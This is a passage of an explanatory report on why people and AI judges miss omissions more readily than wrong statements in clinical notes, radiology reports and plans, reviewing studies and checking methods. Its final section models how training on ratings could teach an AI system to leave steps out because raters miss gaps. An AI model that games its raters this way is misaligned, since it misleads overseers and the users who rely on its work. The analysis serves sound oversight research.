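In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that the physician could edit before sending. Fourteen replies were sound, and the other four each had one serious flaw.

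| Flaw in the reply | Kind |
|---|---|
| The name of a medication has a typo | commission |
| The advice on COVID-19 vaccination is out of date | commission |
| The reply overlooks urgent signs of a possible blood clot | omission |
| The reply overlooks signs of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child | omission |

A child with ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes, needs emergency treatment. The AI-written reply offered general advice about stomach viruses.

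According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each of the four flaws was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flaws, and only one physician corrected all four.

The 20 physicians had four flaws each to find, or 80 in total, and caught about 27. No single flaw can account for more than seven of those catches, so the physicians must have caught all four at similar rates. Medical Economics reports that five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis omission. The physicians did not catch the typo and the outdated advice far more often than the missing warnings, as would be expected if the laboratory effect carried over to this task at full strength.

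Some of the physicians barely checked the replies. Between 35% and 45% sent each flawed reply unedited. At least 65% missed each flaw, so others must have edited the reply and left the flaw in.

### What two flaws of each kind can show

Biro and colleagues had 40 judgements of omissions and 40 of commissions. With so few, chance alone can easily move the difference between the two catch rates by 20 percentage points in either direction. They could therefore have missed a gap among the physicians nearly as large as the one Maki found between added and deleted details after ten minutes. Researchers would need about 330 independent reviews of each kind of flaw to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between catch rates of 35% and 25%.

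The result also depends on which flaws the replies contained, a problem that including more physicians would not have solved. A typo in a drug's name is easy to miss, much as readers often miss a repeated "the", and a physician can spot outdated vaccination advice only if she knows the current advice. Both are errors of commission that are fairly hard to catch. If one of the replies had recommended ten times the correct dose, the physicians might have caught it much more often, and the study would then have seemed to confirm the laboratory effect.

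The physicians also had two advantages over an engineer looking for the missing restore test in version B of the migration plan. The reply about the child suggested a stomach virus, so a physician who suspected ketoacidosis had a wrong statement to object to. She could also have reached her own diagnosis from the parent's message before reading the reply.

Low attention could also have hidden a difference. Suppose the physicians read only 40% of the replies closely, and a close reader catches 85% of commissions and 65% of omissions. Their overall catch rates would be 34% and 26%. The 20-point gap would shrink to eight points, too small for this study to detect. The physicians had reason to read less closely, since most of the replies were fine. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI, and 75% thought its replies were safe to use.

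The study therefore counts against a large and general disadvantage for omissions in this kind of work, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

### Radiologists and reports that contradict themselves

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, took 100 emergency reports from a Chinese hospital and planted 64 errors in half of them. Twelve radiologists then looked for the errors: four seniors, four less experienced attending radiologists, and four residents, who are still in training.

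Twelve of the errors were omissions, in which a needed word or phrase was missing. For example, "no fracture" might become "fracture", or a finding described in the body of the report might be left out of its conclusion. The rest were commissions, such as an inserted wrong word, a misspelling, "left" instead of "right", or millimetres instead of centimetres. Adding up the individual scores gives these catch rates.

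| Radiologists | Omissions caught | Other errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 75% | 82% |
| Attending radiologists | 67% | 67% |
| Residents | 44% | 46% |
| All twelve | 62% | 65% |

Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions. (The paper's abstract lists 25% for one resident, but the 42% in the detailed results fits that resident's total.) They raised false alarms on only 2% to 8% of the reports, so they did not reach these rates by flagging reports indiscriminately.

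Detection rates varied more among types of commission than between omissions and commissions. The radiologists caught 73% of left–right confusions but only 55% of miscellaneous errors, such as wrong dates and units. Their rate for omissions fell between these two and was close to their rate for inserted words. Whether omissions seem harder to catch than commissions therefore depends on which commissions they are compared with.

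Experience made a large difference, but it helped with both kinds of error. The seniors had the widest gap, as one would expect if inattention hides a gap among weaker reviewers. However, the seniors' gap is only three or four catches out of 48, and it depends on the same dozen omissions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected real errors for *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, because planted errors may not resemble the ones radiologists make. Two senior radiologists read 95,582 reports from one hospital and confirmed at least one error in 4,431 of them. Three other radiologists, with three to ten years of experience, then reviewed 300 of the flawed reports, spending about a minute on each. They found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors.

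Wang and colleagues grouped omissions with contradictions, such as a report that describes a clear fracture and then concludes that there is none. The radiologists did not consistently do worse on this group than on factual errors. This is only weak evidence about omissions, because contradictions are errors of commission, and a radiologist who noticed a missing finding but filed it under the wrong heading got no credit.

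Using real errors can also bias the results, because the researchers could count an error only if the two seniors had found it. If omissions are hard to notice, the seniors will have missed some, and the test would include only the easier ones, inflating the reviewers' catch rate. Planted flaws avoid this bias because the researchers know what they removed.

In both radiology studies, a reader could find the omissions by comparing one part of the report with another, for example when the body describes a lung nodule that the conclusion does not mention. Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded findings that were absent from the whole report, since a reviewer could discover those only by looking at the scan. The missing restore test in version B is the kind of omission they excluded.

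### Clinicians who had the source

A reviewer who has the original material can check for content missing from the whole document. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians an AI-written summary and its source, which was either the transcript of a doctor's conversation with a patient or the records of a hospital stay. The clinicians highlighted every important sentence in the source that the summary did not cover, and then edited the summary.

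Each clinician reviewed 25 documents. In 38 of the 75 reviews they worked without help, and in the rest they saw flags from an AI tool that looks for omissions and invented content. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average. They took their time, spending more than 11 minutes per review, and knew they were looking for missing content. They were also authors of the paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reasonably treats their result as an optimistic upper bound for ordinary reviewers.

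The clinicians' results varied widely around the average. Two found 70% and 63% of the omissions, while the third found 20%. The third may have been less careful, or may have had a stricter idea of what belongs in a summary.

The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because people disagree about what counts as an omission. GPT-5, a language model, produced the official list of omissions, using a human-written summary as its guide. In one conversation, a man with heart failure saw his doctor after an emergency visit. The list included two omissions from the AI's summary of that conversation: the man had no vision problems after a cataract operation, and he was doing well after that operation and the removal of a skin cancer. A doctor could defend leaving either out of a note about heart failure.

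The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of these were on the list. Some of the rest were probably false alarms and others reasonable differences of opinion, but the figures don't show how many there were of each. Two clinicians who independently marked up a sample of these documents also did not fully agree with each other about what had been omitted. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.85 for the hospital summaries and 0.72 for the conversations.

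*OmitEHR* (2026) shows that clinicians also disagree when possible omissions are pointed out to them. An AI system proposed ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries, and two clinicians judged every proposal. On average, at least one clinician accepted 5.64 of the ten, but both accepted only 2.84, about half as many.

Bedi and colleagues' nearest figure for commissions is the 47% of invented sentences that clinicians working without help removed or rewrote. This isn't directly comparable with the 50.4% for omissions, because the clinicians only had to highlight an omission, whereas an invented sentence counted only if they changed it. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, and so would have removed many invented sentences without necessarily noticing that they were false.

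The flags had a modest influence on the clinicians' own searches. With the tool on, clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves, an improvement that was not statistically reliable. They highlighted only about half of the sentences that the tool flagged as omitted, though many of those flags were wrong. Together, the tool's flags and the clinicians' highlights covered 79% of the omissions, but that figure doesn't measure how many were added to the summary. According to an automated check, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinicians had the tool.

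*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a separate test in which two physicians judged whether a clinical text contained a wrong statement, and were right 81% and 69% of the time. These scores can't be fairly compared with the 50.4% for omissions, because they include sound texts that the physicians correctly passed, and someone who guesses can get many of those right. A fair test of whether people catch wrong statements more often than omissions would put both in the same documents and have the same reviewers check them.

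### Why the laboratory gap may not appear

Laboratory tasks often produce large differences between presence and absence, but the medical studies show small ones or none. Their small samples could explain this, as could several features of the medical work.

Expertise may explain some of this difference, but it can't explain all of it. A physician who knows the signs of ketoacidosis doesn't have to discover that a missing warning matters, as the pigeons and card-sorters struggled to do with absent features. But the residents in the radiology study had the least experience and showed almost no gap, and experience helped the mechanics in the fault-tree experiments only a little.

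A standard format probably also helps reviewers notice omissions. An emergency radiology report has separate sections for findings and the conclusion, and a reader expects every important finding to appear in both. This makes a finding missing from the conclusion easier to notice, like a missing J in a written-out alphabet.

Access to the source may matter most. A clinician who reads "I'm allergic to penicillin" in a transcript can look for the allergy in the note without having to think of it herself. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could use their written brief in the same way. The source doesn't guarantee success, as the clinicians who found only half of the omissions show, but it lets reviewers make many specific checks instead of asking what might be missing.

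Repetition can make an omission harder for a reviewer to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* mapped where clinical notes state each fact and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. If an allergy is missing from the allergy list but appears in a later paragraph, a reviewer may remember seeing it and assume the list is complete. A doctor who consults only the list will miss the allergy. The paper found no published figure for how often people catch omissions of this kind.

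These explanations suggest that how often raters catch omissions will depend on the kind of AI work. When an AI system summarises a contract or a set of interviews, the rater can open the originals, as the clinicians did, and she may catch omissions at about the same rate as commissions. When it writes a migration plan, she has no source that lists the restore test. The summaries that the three clinicians reviewed were also short, averaging fewer than 30 sentences, and a patient's message is shorter still. A rater with a 40-page plan has to remember much more text before she can tell that something is missing.

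A better test would use the same content for both kinds of flaw. Researchers could take a set of sound plans and make two flawed copies of each, one missing a step such as the restore test and one with that step done wrong, such as by restoring last year's backup. Different engineers would review each copy, and others would review the sound original to measure the false-alarm rate. If half of the engineers also had a list of requirements, the test would show whether having something to compare the plan with eliminates the difference in how often they catch missing and incorrect steps.

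### How common omissions are

Omissions are very common in AI-written clinical notes, which makes it more important that reviewers catch them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. In *OmitEHR*, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 hospital summaries. The AI system had searched each summary for omissions, so the result shows how many summaries contain one, but not how common omissions are compared with other errors.

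Clinicians leave facts out of their notes too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an audit of 53 clinician-written notes against the consultation transcripts, in which 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. In the real radiology reports that Shen and colleagues examined, omissions were the most common type of confirmed error (56 of 117).

The share of documents found to have an omission depends heavily on how reviewers count. Bedi and colleagues cite rates from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in an evaluation of whole patient visits. A stricter audit, by the same research team as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, verified an omission in 87 of 565 notes (15%) from three commercial products. The team also found that the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the reviewer's instructions. A note is supposed to be shorter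 than the conversation it records, so every audit needs a rule for what the writer may leave out.

Human auditors presumably miss omissions, as other reviewers do. If they miss omissions and commissions equally often, their totals are too low but the proportions are about right. If they miss omissions more often, omissions make up an even larger share of errors than the audits suggest.

When most flaws are omissions, most of the flaws reviewers miss will be omissions too, even if reviewers catch omissions and commissions at the same rate. Suppose a batch of AI-written notes contains 70 omissions and 30 commissions. Reviewers who catch 30% of each will miss 49 omissions and 21 commissions, so omissions make up 70% of the missed flaws. If they instead catch 25% of omissions and 35% of commissions, that share rises only to 73%.

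## How often AI judges catch omissions, and what improves them

A company might use an AI judge to look for omissions that human reviewers miss, since it can read a whole note or plan for a few cents. Researchers test these judges much as they test people, by planting flaws in documents and counting how many the judge finds. AI judges are usually much worse at finding omissions than errors of commission, but they improve when they first list what a document should contain and then look for each item.

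### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on an easier task than reviewing a plan. Each model saw a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). A simple program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions.

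The researchers scored each list with a measure called F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the share of the missing lines that the model listed, and P is the share of its listed lines that were really missing. A model that copied out the whole poem would have a perfect R but a low P.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on pull requests. Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset, the three models tested this way scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests.

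This comparison was a little unfair, because a line about Harry Potter is easy to spot in a poem. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted made-up lines that suited each document, such as plausible clauses in legal contracts. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku still found nearly all the lines added to pull requests and were much worse at finding deleted ones, so the odd content of the added lines can't explain the whole difference.

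The public leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* covers only the 14 models from 2025. Tong and colleagues tested newer models, but not on poems or number sequences.

### Why a gap may be hard for a language model

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each piece of a text influences the model's next step. Each piece has a key, a list of numbers that roughly describes its content. The model compares the keys with a query, another list of numbers that describes what would be useful at that point. The weight on piece i is

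wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d),

where q is the query, kᵢ is the key of piece i and d is the length of the lists. The sum covers only the text that is there. An added line has keys that a query can match, but a deleted line has none. Because the weights always add up to 1, the model's attention goes to other text instead.

To test this idea, the researchers marked each deleted line with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. But the markers also show where the gaps are, which would help any reader, so the improvement doesn't prove that attention is the cause. A company also can't use markers to check a plan, because it would already have to know where the gaps were.

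Attention can also represent some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature inside a language model that a certain word activates, unless "twitter" also appears in the text and draws attention away. The feature's activity thus partly reflects the absence of "twitter". Language models may therefore be better at checking for a specific item, such as a restore test in a plan, than at answering an open question about whether anything is missing.

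### Checking clinical notes against a transcript

Someone judging a clinical note has no complete version to compare it with, but may have a transcript of the consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI judges in this position. The researchers used AI models to list the facts in each transcript, corrected a note until it covered them, and then made flawed copies with one error each. This produced 500 pairs of a correct note and a flawed one. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has something added or altered in the other 202. The omissions were hard to make because clinical notes repeat facts. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the researchers' checks.

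The researchers built eight judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Every judge checked whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and half also checked whether the note left out anything important. Half answered yes or no, and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked half of the judges once and the other half eight times, combining the answers.

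To compare the judges, they used paired discrimination,

P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ P(both score the same).

A judge that always puts the flawed note below the correct one scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. The table gives the results for 495 of the pairs. Its last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note when given only that note and the transcript.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Commission pairs | Omission pairs | Catch rate for omissions | False-alarm rate |
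|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
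| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Four of these eight judges were not told to look for omissions, so their poor results are unsurprising, but the four that were told to scored only 0.54 to 0.63. None of the eight would be much use in practice, because the two with the highest catch rates also flagged about a third of the correct notes, and the other six flagged flawed and correct notes about equally often.

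All eight judges used the same GPT model with reasoning switched off, because the researchers wanted to match the cost and speed of the checks companies run. When they repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, the judges still caught a much larger share of commissions than omissions. But one Gemini judge caught about 20% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%, which none of the GPT judges managed. The Gemini model can't run without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

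### Rewording, voting and searching for a better prompt

Telling a judge to look for omissions mostly makes it flag more notes, whether or not anything is missing. In the yes-or-no designs, the instruction raised the catch rate from about 10% to about 40%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from about 8% to 32%, so the judge did not become much better at telling notes with omissions from complete ones.

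Instructing a judge to report omissions worked better. The researchers tested this on a judge their company already used, whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". When they deleted that line, the catch rate fell slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding the instruction raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, and the researchers consider anything above 10% too high for practical use.

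Asking a judge eight times instead of once raised its paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.01 to 0.05. Combining answers helps when a judge detects an omission only some of the time. If it never detects that, for example, a penicillin allergy is missing, eight answers contain no more information than one.

The researchers also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In the main search, the winning prompts showed no real improvement on 47 consultations that the program had not used. An earlier search produced a prompt telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. That prompt also did badly, but the judge had reasoning switched off and so had no room to write out the list.

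### Listing the facts first

The researchers then tried two ways of giving the judge that room. One is a pipeline in which an AI model first lists about 39 facts from the transcript, without seeing the note. The next step removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. The judge then makes a closed check for each one, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

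The pipeline caught 24.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Its catch rate for critical omissions was 39.7%.

The other method reran the prompt from the earlier search with reasoning switched on. It flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, and caught 36.9% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It cost less than 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it produced only a score, while the pipeline names the missing fact, which a doctor can check straight away.

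Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, and both methods work as well as they did in the test. Both would miss most of the flawed notes. The pipeline would flag 37 of the 150 flawed notes and 23 of the 850 sound ones. The single prompt would flag 55 flawed notes and 53 sound ones, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for some of the improvement, but most of it comes from requiring a separate answer for each item. In a separate test with 131 omission pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57. A judge that had the pipeline's list in its prompt but gave a single overall score reached 0.63. A simpler pipeline that made a closed check of each fact reached 0.79.

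The way the pipeline combines those answers also affects how many omissions it catches. Correct notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. One missing fact out of 38 changes the average by less than three percentage points, however dangerous it is to leave out. With false alarms held at 2.1%, flagging notes by their average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%. Similarly, a migration plan without a restore test could score 39 out of 40 on a rubric that weights its 40 items equally.

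The rule about critical facts requires someone to decide which facts are critical. Two AI models that graded the same details without written guidance agreed barely more often than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). Agreement was 0.66 with a written guide, but that test also used different models and details.

Employees of Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, wrote the paper and designed the pipeline. They have published their prompts and nearly all their data. A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten cases where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which judge had said what, and sided with the pipeline every time.

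The test may also be circular, because the pipeline finds omissions much as the researchers made them, by listing the facts in the transcript. A fact that the AI models overlooked could be missing from both lists. This is probably not a large problem, because the list-making step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written into consultations they composed.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning alone improves a judge, though not every prompt benefits equally. The table shows paired discrimination on the same 131 omission pairs.

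| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, support and completeness | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The same prompt with a list of facts | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Handwritten prompt about omissions, with eight examples | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Prompt that says to list facts first | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Simpler pipeline with closed checks | 0.79 | not tested |

With reasoning, the ordinary prompt did as well as the prompt that told the judge to list facts first, so reasoning may contribute more to the cheaper method's performance than the instruction does. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would also have given them a usable cut-off for flagging notes. The evidence for closed checks is stronger in the pipeline, which did best without reasoning at the checking step.

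Judges with reasoning got better at catching both omissions and commissions, but the gap between the two grew. However, this part of the test had only 20 commission pairs.

### Where the improved judges fail

A judge that only checks for listed facts can miss invented ones. A note that records an examination that never took place may still contain every fact on the list. The pipeline scored only 0.66 on commission pairs, below all eight ordinary judges, so a company that used it would need another judge to look for invented content. The single prompt with reasoning scored 0.98 on the same pairs.

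Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these 57 omissions, and the single prompt caught four, or 7%, about the same as its false-alarm rate. In most of these notes, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might not look.

The same could happen with a migration plan. If the summary includes the line "backups will be tested" but none of the forty steps is a backup test, a judge that checks whether the plan mentions one will answer yes. A more specific closed check would be whether any step has someone restore the backup before the switch-over. The researchers suggest checking each section of a note separately, but have not tested this.

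The thresholds also failed to carry over to real notes. Of 261 notes from three commercial products, 87 had a verified omission. The pipeline caught 51.7% of those 87 but also flagged 22.4% of the other notes, while the single prompt caught 85.1% but flagged 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the original check missed.

After the researchers set a stricter threshold on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best ordinary judge, without any adjustment, caught 29.9% with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The single prompt was still ahead, but mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

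### Answer keys with planted mistakes

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when AI models reviewed answer keys. Each of the 240 keys listed the words that can express a certain meaning. They added two wrong words to a key or deleted two right ones, then asked a model to correct it.

| Model | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words wrongly added to each correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
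| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest model restored more missing words, but it also proposed more than five additions to a key that was already complete.

Part of the gap comes from the task itself, because a reviewer has to name an omission before asking about it. Suppose a key has seven words, two of them wrong. Crossing out two words at random would catch 29% of the wrong ones on average, but adding two random words from a dictionary would almost never restore a missing one.

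To remove that difficulty, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and an answer key for that list, so any word missing from the key was visible in the list. The model caught 94% of the wrong words in the key, but it also removed words from 64% of correct keys. It restored 64% of the missing words, but added words to 54% of correct keys. Subtracting the false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points could be due to chance. Whether the model added words seems to have depended little on whether any were missing.

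When there is a short rule to apply, reasoning largely solves the related problem of writing a complete key, as GPT-5.1's listing scores showed. Writing a short program to pick out the words also works. Even the smallest model tested scored almost 1 this way, compared with 0.26 when it listed the words itself.

For gaps that a rule can define, a company should therefore ask the model to write a program that checks for them, then run it. For example, a program could confirm that every table in the old database also exists in the new one. But no short rule defines everything a migration plan should cover, and reasoning helps less reliably there.

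### Do people and AI judges fail for the same reasons?

Language models find added text easily but struggle to find deleted text, and Fu and colleagues argue from this that the models fail "for completely different reasons than humans do". But they didn't test any people, and people can show the same contrast. Maki's readers noticed added details more often than deleted ones.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also suggests that the gap may be specific to machines, since the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages didn't show it, though the paper calls this comparison only indicative. Those physicians had only four flaws to find, and no human has reviewed the 500 pairs of notes.

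Some explanations apply only to people or only to AI judges. Maki's students had to remember the earlier text, and people also get tired and skip lines. An AI judge has the whole transcript and note in its input and doesn't get tired or skip lines, so its failures need another explanation. The attention hypothesis is one candidate, but it concerns how a model processes text and is no reason to expect the same failure in people.

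Other explanations could apply to both people and AI judges. The mechanics who judged an incomplete fault tree surely knew that ignition systems fail, but apparently didn't use that knowledge. Similarly, an AI judge could probably tell whether a note records the patient's allergy if asked, but it may not check without being asked.

Checklists may help both people and language models notice omissions, but this doesn't mean that both miss them for the same reason. A checklist provides the question that the reviewer didn't ask, whether the reviewer was a tired person, an inexperienced one or a language model.

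The causes matter when a company decides how to combine human and AI reviewers, because an AI judge adds little if it misses the same omissions as the human reviewer. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to give people and AI judges the same documents and compare which omissions each group missed.

### When the judge's list has the same gaps

The judges of clinical notes could take their lists from a transcript, which records what the patient said even if the note omits it. A judge of a migration plan has the company's request and its own general knowledge, and the request may not mention backups at all. If the same AI model wrote the plan and judges it, it may well leave the restore test off its list for the same reason that it left the test out of the plan.

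Closed checks would then make the problem harder to see. Suppose a plan needs to cover 40 considerations, but the judge lists only 28, all of them in the plan. The judge will report 28 out of 28, and a manager who reads the result will have no reason to suspect that the list was incomplete.

AI models leave important things out of what they write. In *IatroBench* (2026), an AI judge, Claude Opus, scored how much harm six models' answers to clinical questions could do. The models' average scores for harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while none averaged more than 0.61 for harm from commissions. If the judge overlooked some omissions, the true scores for omission harm would be higher.

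Checking its own work doesn't seem to improve a model's results. Chen and colleagues had four models judge the answers they pooled from ten attempts at a key. The results were no better overall than a single attempt, partly because the models were poor at recognising their own wrong answers.

Different judges may miss different omissions. The pipeline and the single prompt caught partly different ones, even though both used the same GPT model for their checks. Together they flagged at least one flawed note from 84 of 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the single prompt alone. A model from another developer might catch more, but it could also miss many of the same omissions if it learned from much the same manuals and web pages. A list based on the company's own incident reports would be more independent, because it would include failures that nobody had anticipated.

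Chen and colleagues had more success when they used evidence from outside the model. They kept only the AI-written software tests that accepted a program already known to work. This discarded most of the tests, but the share of correct programs that the tests wrongly rejected fell from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less.

A company could try something similar with a judge's list. Running the list on an old plan that worked would expose items the judge demands unnecessarily. Finding missing items would require an old plan that failed. If the company has already lost its orders because of version B's untested backup, and the judge still passes that plan, somebody needs to add a restore test to the list.

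## When the writer gains by leaving something out

In the example so far, the planner left the restore test out of version B by mistake. But a writer can also gain by leaving something out, if readers react less to a gap than to bad news or a visible error. Economists have mostly studied people who withhold information on purpose. Training on ratings could teach an AI system to leave things out even if it has no intention of hiding anything.

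### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose a city gives each restaurant a hygiene score from 1 to 5, with equal numbers at each score, and lets owners decide whether to put the score in the window, but doesn't let them post a false one. If every window were empty, a diner would expect the average score, 3, so restaurants with a 4 or a 5 would gain by displaying theirs. An empty window would then mean a 1, a 2 or a 3, with an average of 2, so restaurants with a 3 would display their scores too. Restaurants with a 2 would follow for the same reason, and after that an empty window could only mean a 1.

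Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. It works only if diners notice the empty window and ask why it is empty. If they go on expecting a 3, restaurants with a 1 or a 2 do better by not displaying their scores. If unravelling always worked, the city would have little need to make owners display them.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

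The diner knows that every restaurant has a score and can see when one is missing. A rater has a harder task because the rater has no cue that a migration plan should include a restore test.

### Numbers that stayed off the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment in which people had to allow for information they weren't shown. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed. It added numbers from the other side only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

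In one task, the first number was 150, so participants had good reason to guess "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. Both hidden numbers had to be below 100, because the computer would have shown anything higher. The possible numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would answer 130. The median answer among the 74 participants was 120.

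A control group of 38 saw the same numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden one. Their median answer was 110, so people could do the arithmetic once the numbers were on the screen.

The computer picked one of each participant's answers at random for payment, usually an estimate. An exact estimate earned €18, and one that was wrong by 10 earned nothing. People who had to infer the hidden numbers could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

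Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 means the person allowed for the hidden numbers correctly and 1 means they ignored them. In this version and two similar ones, about 60% of participants most often gave answers at one end of the scale or the other. Rassin found a similar pattern with his cat problems, where many students solved either all the absence problems or none.

Another 75 people first completed six tasks with feedback on the true average and what their estimate would have earned. They ignored the hidden numbers as much as everyone else did. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' result, but people received feedback in only three rounds and learned from it that they were wrong, not why. A rater who hears only that a migration failed is in a similar position.

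A one-line hint on the screen to pay attention to the numbers not shown worked better, reducing the median neglect score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. But participants knew there were six numbers and could easily work out roughly what the hidden ones were, whereas a rater who gets the same advice still has to think of the restore test.

People also ignored the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to calculate with. In one comparison, some participants saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. The hidden numbers were 70s in both cases, so they were equally easy to infer. Enke concludes that people who are busy calculating are less likely to think of what they can't see. An engineer checking forty commands may be less likely to think of what is missing for the same reason.

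Economists call this mistake selection neglect, because people treat a selected sample as if it were complete. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports it again in an investment game where people learned from others' results.

### How ratings can reward an omission

During training, an AI system might write some migration plans that include a restore test, and some of those tests might contain a mistake, such as a command that restores the backup over the live database. If raters catch such mistakes more often than they notice a missing test, plans with no test may score better on average. The system would then learn to leave the test out without ever comparing the two options.

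A simple model gives the point at which this happens. Let c be the chance that a rater catches an error in the restore test, o the chance that she notices that the test is missing, and f the chance that she wrongly objects to a plan with a sound test. Let p be the chance that the system makes an error when it attempts the test. Each objection costs the plan the same penalty. A plan that attempts the test loses, on average,

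p·c + (1 − p)·f

penalties, and a plan that leaves it out loses o. If c is larger than f, leaving the test out scores better when

p > (o − f) / (c − f).

With c = 0.6, o = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the threshold is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. If the system gets the test wrong 40% of the time, raters will penalise 27 of every 100 plans that include it and 20 of every 100 that leave it out. If the system gets it wrong 10% of the time, they will penalise about 10 or 11 of every 100 plans that include it, so the system does better by including the test.

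If raters catch omissions as often as errors, o equals c and the threshold is 100%, so leaving the test out never scores better, however unreliable the system is. If they notice a missing test no more often than they object to a sound one, the threshold is zero, and leaving the test out scores better if there is any risk of error.

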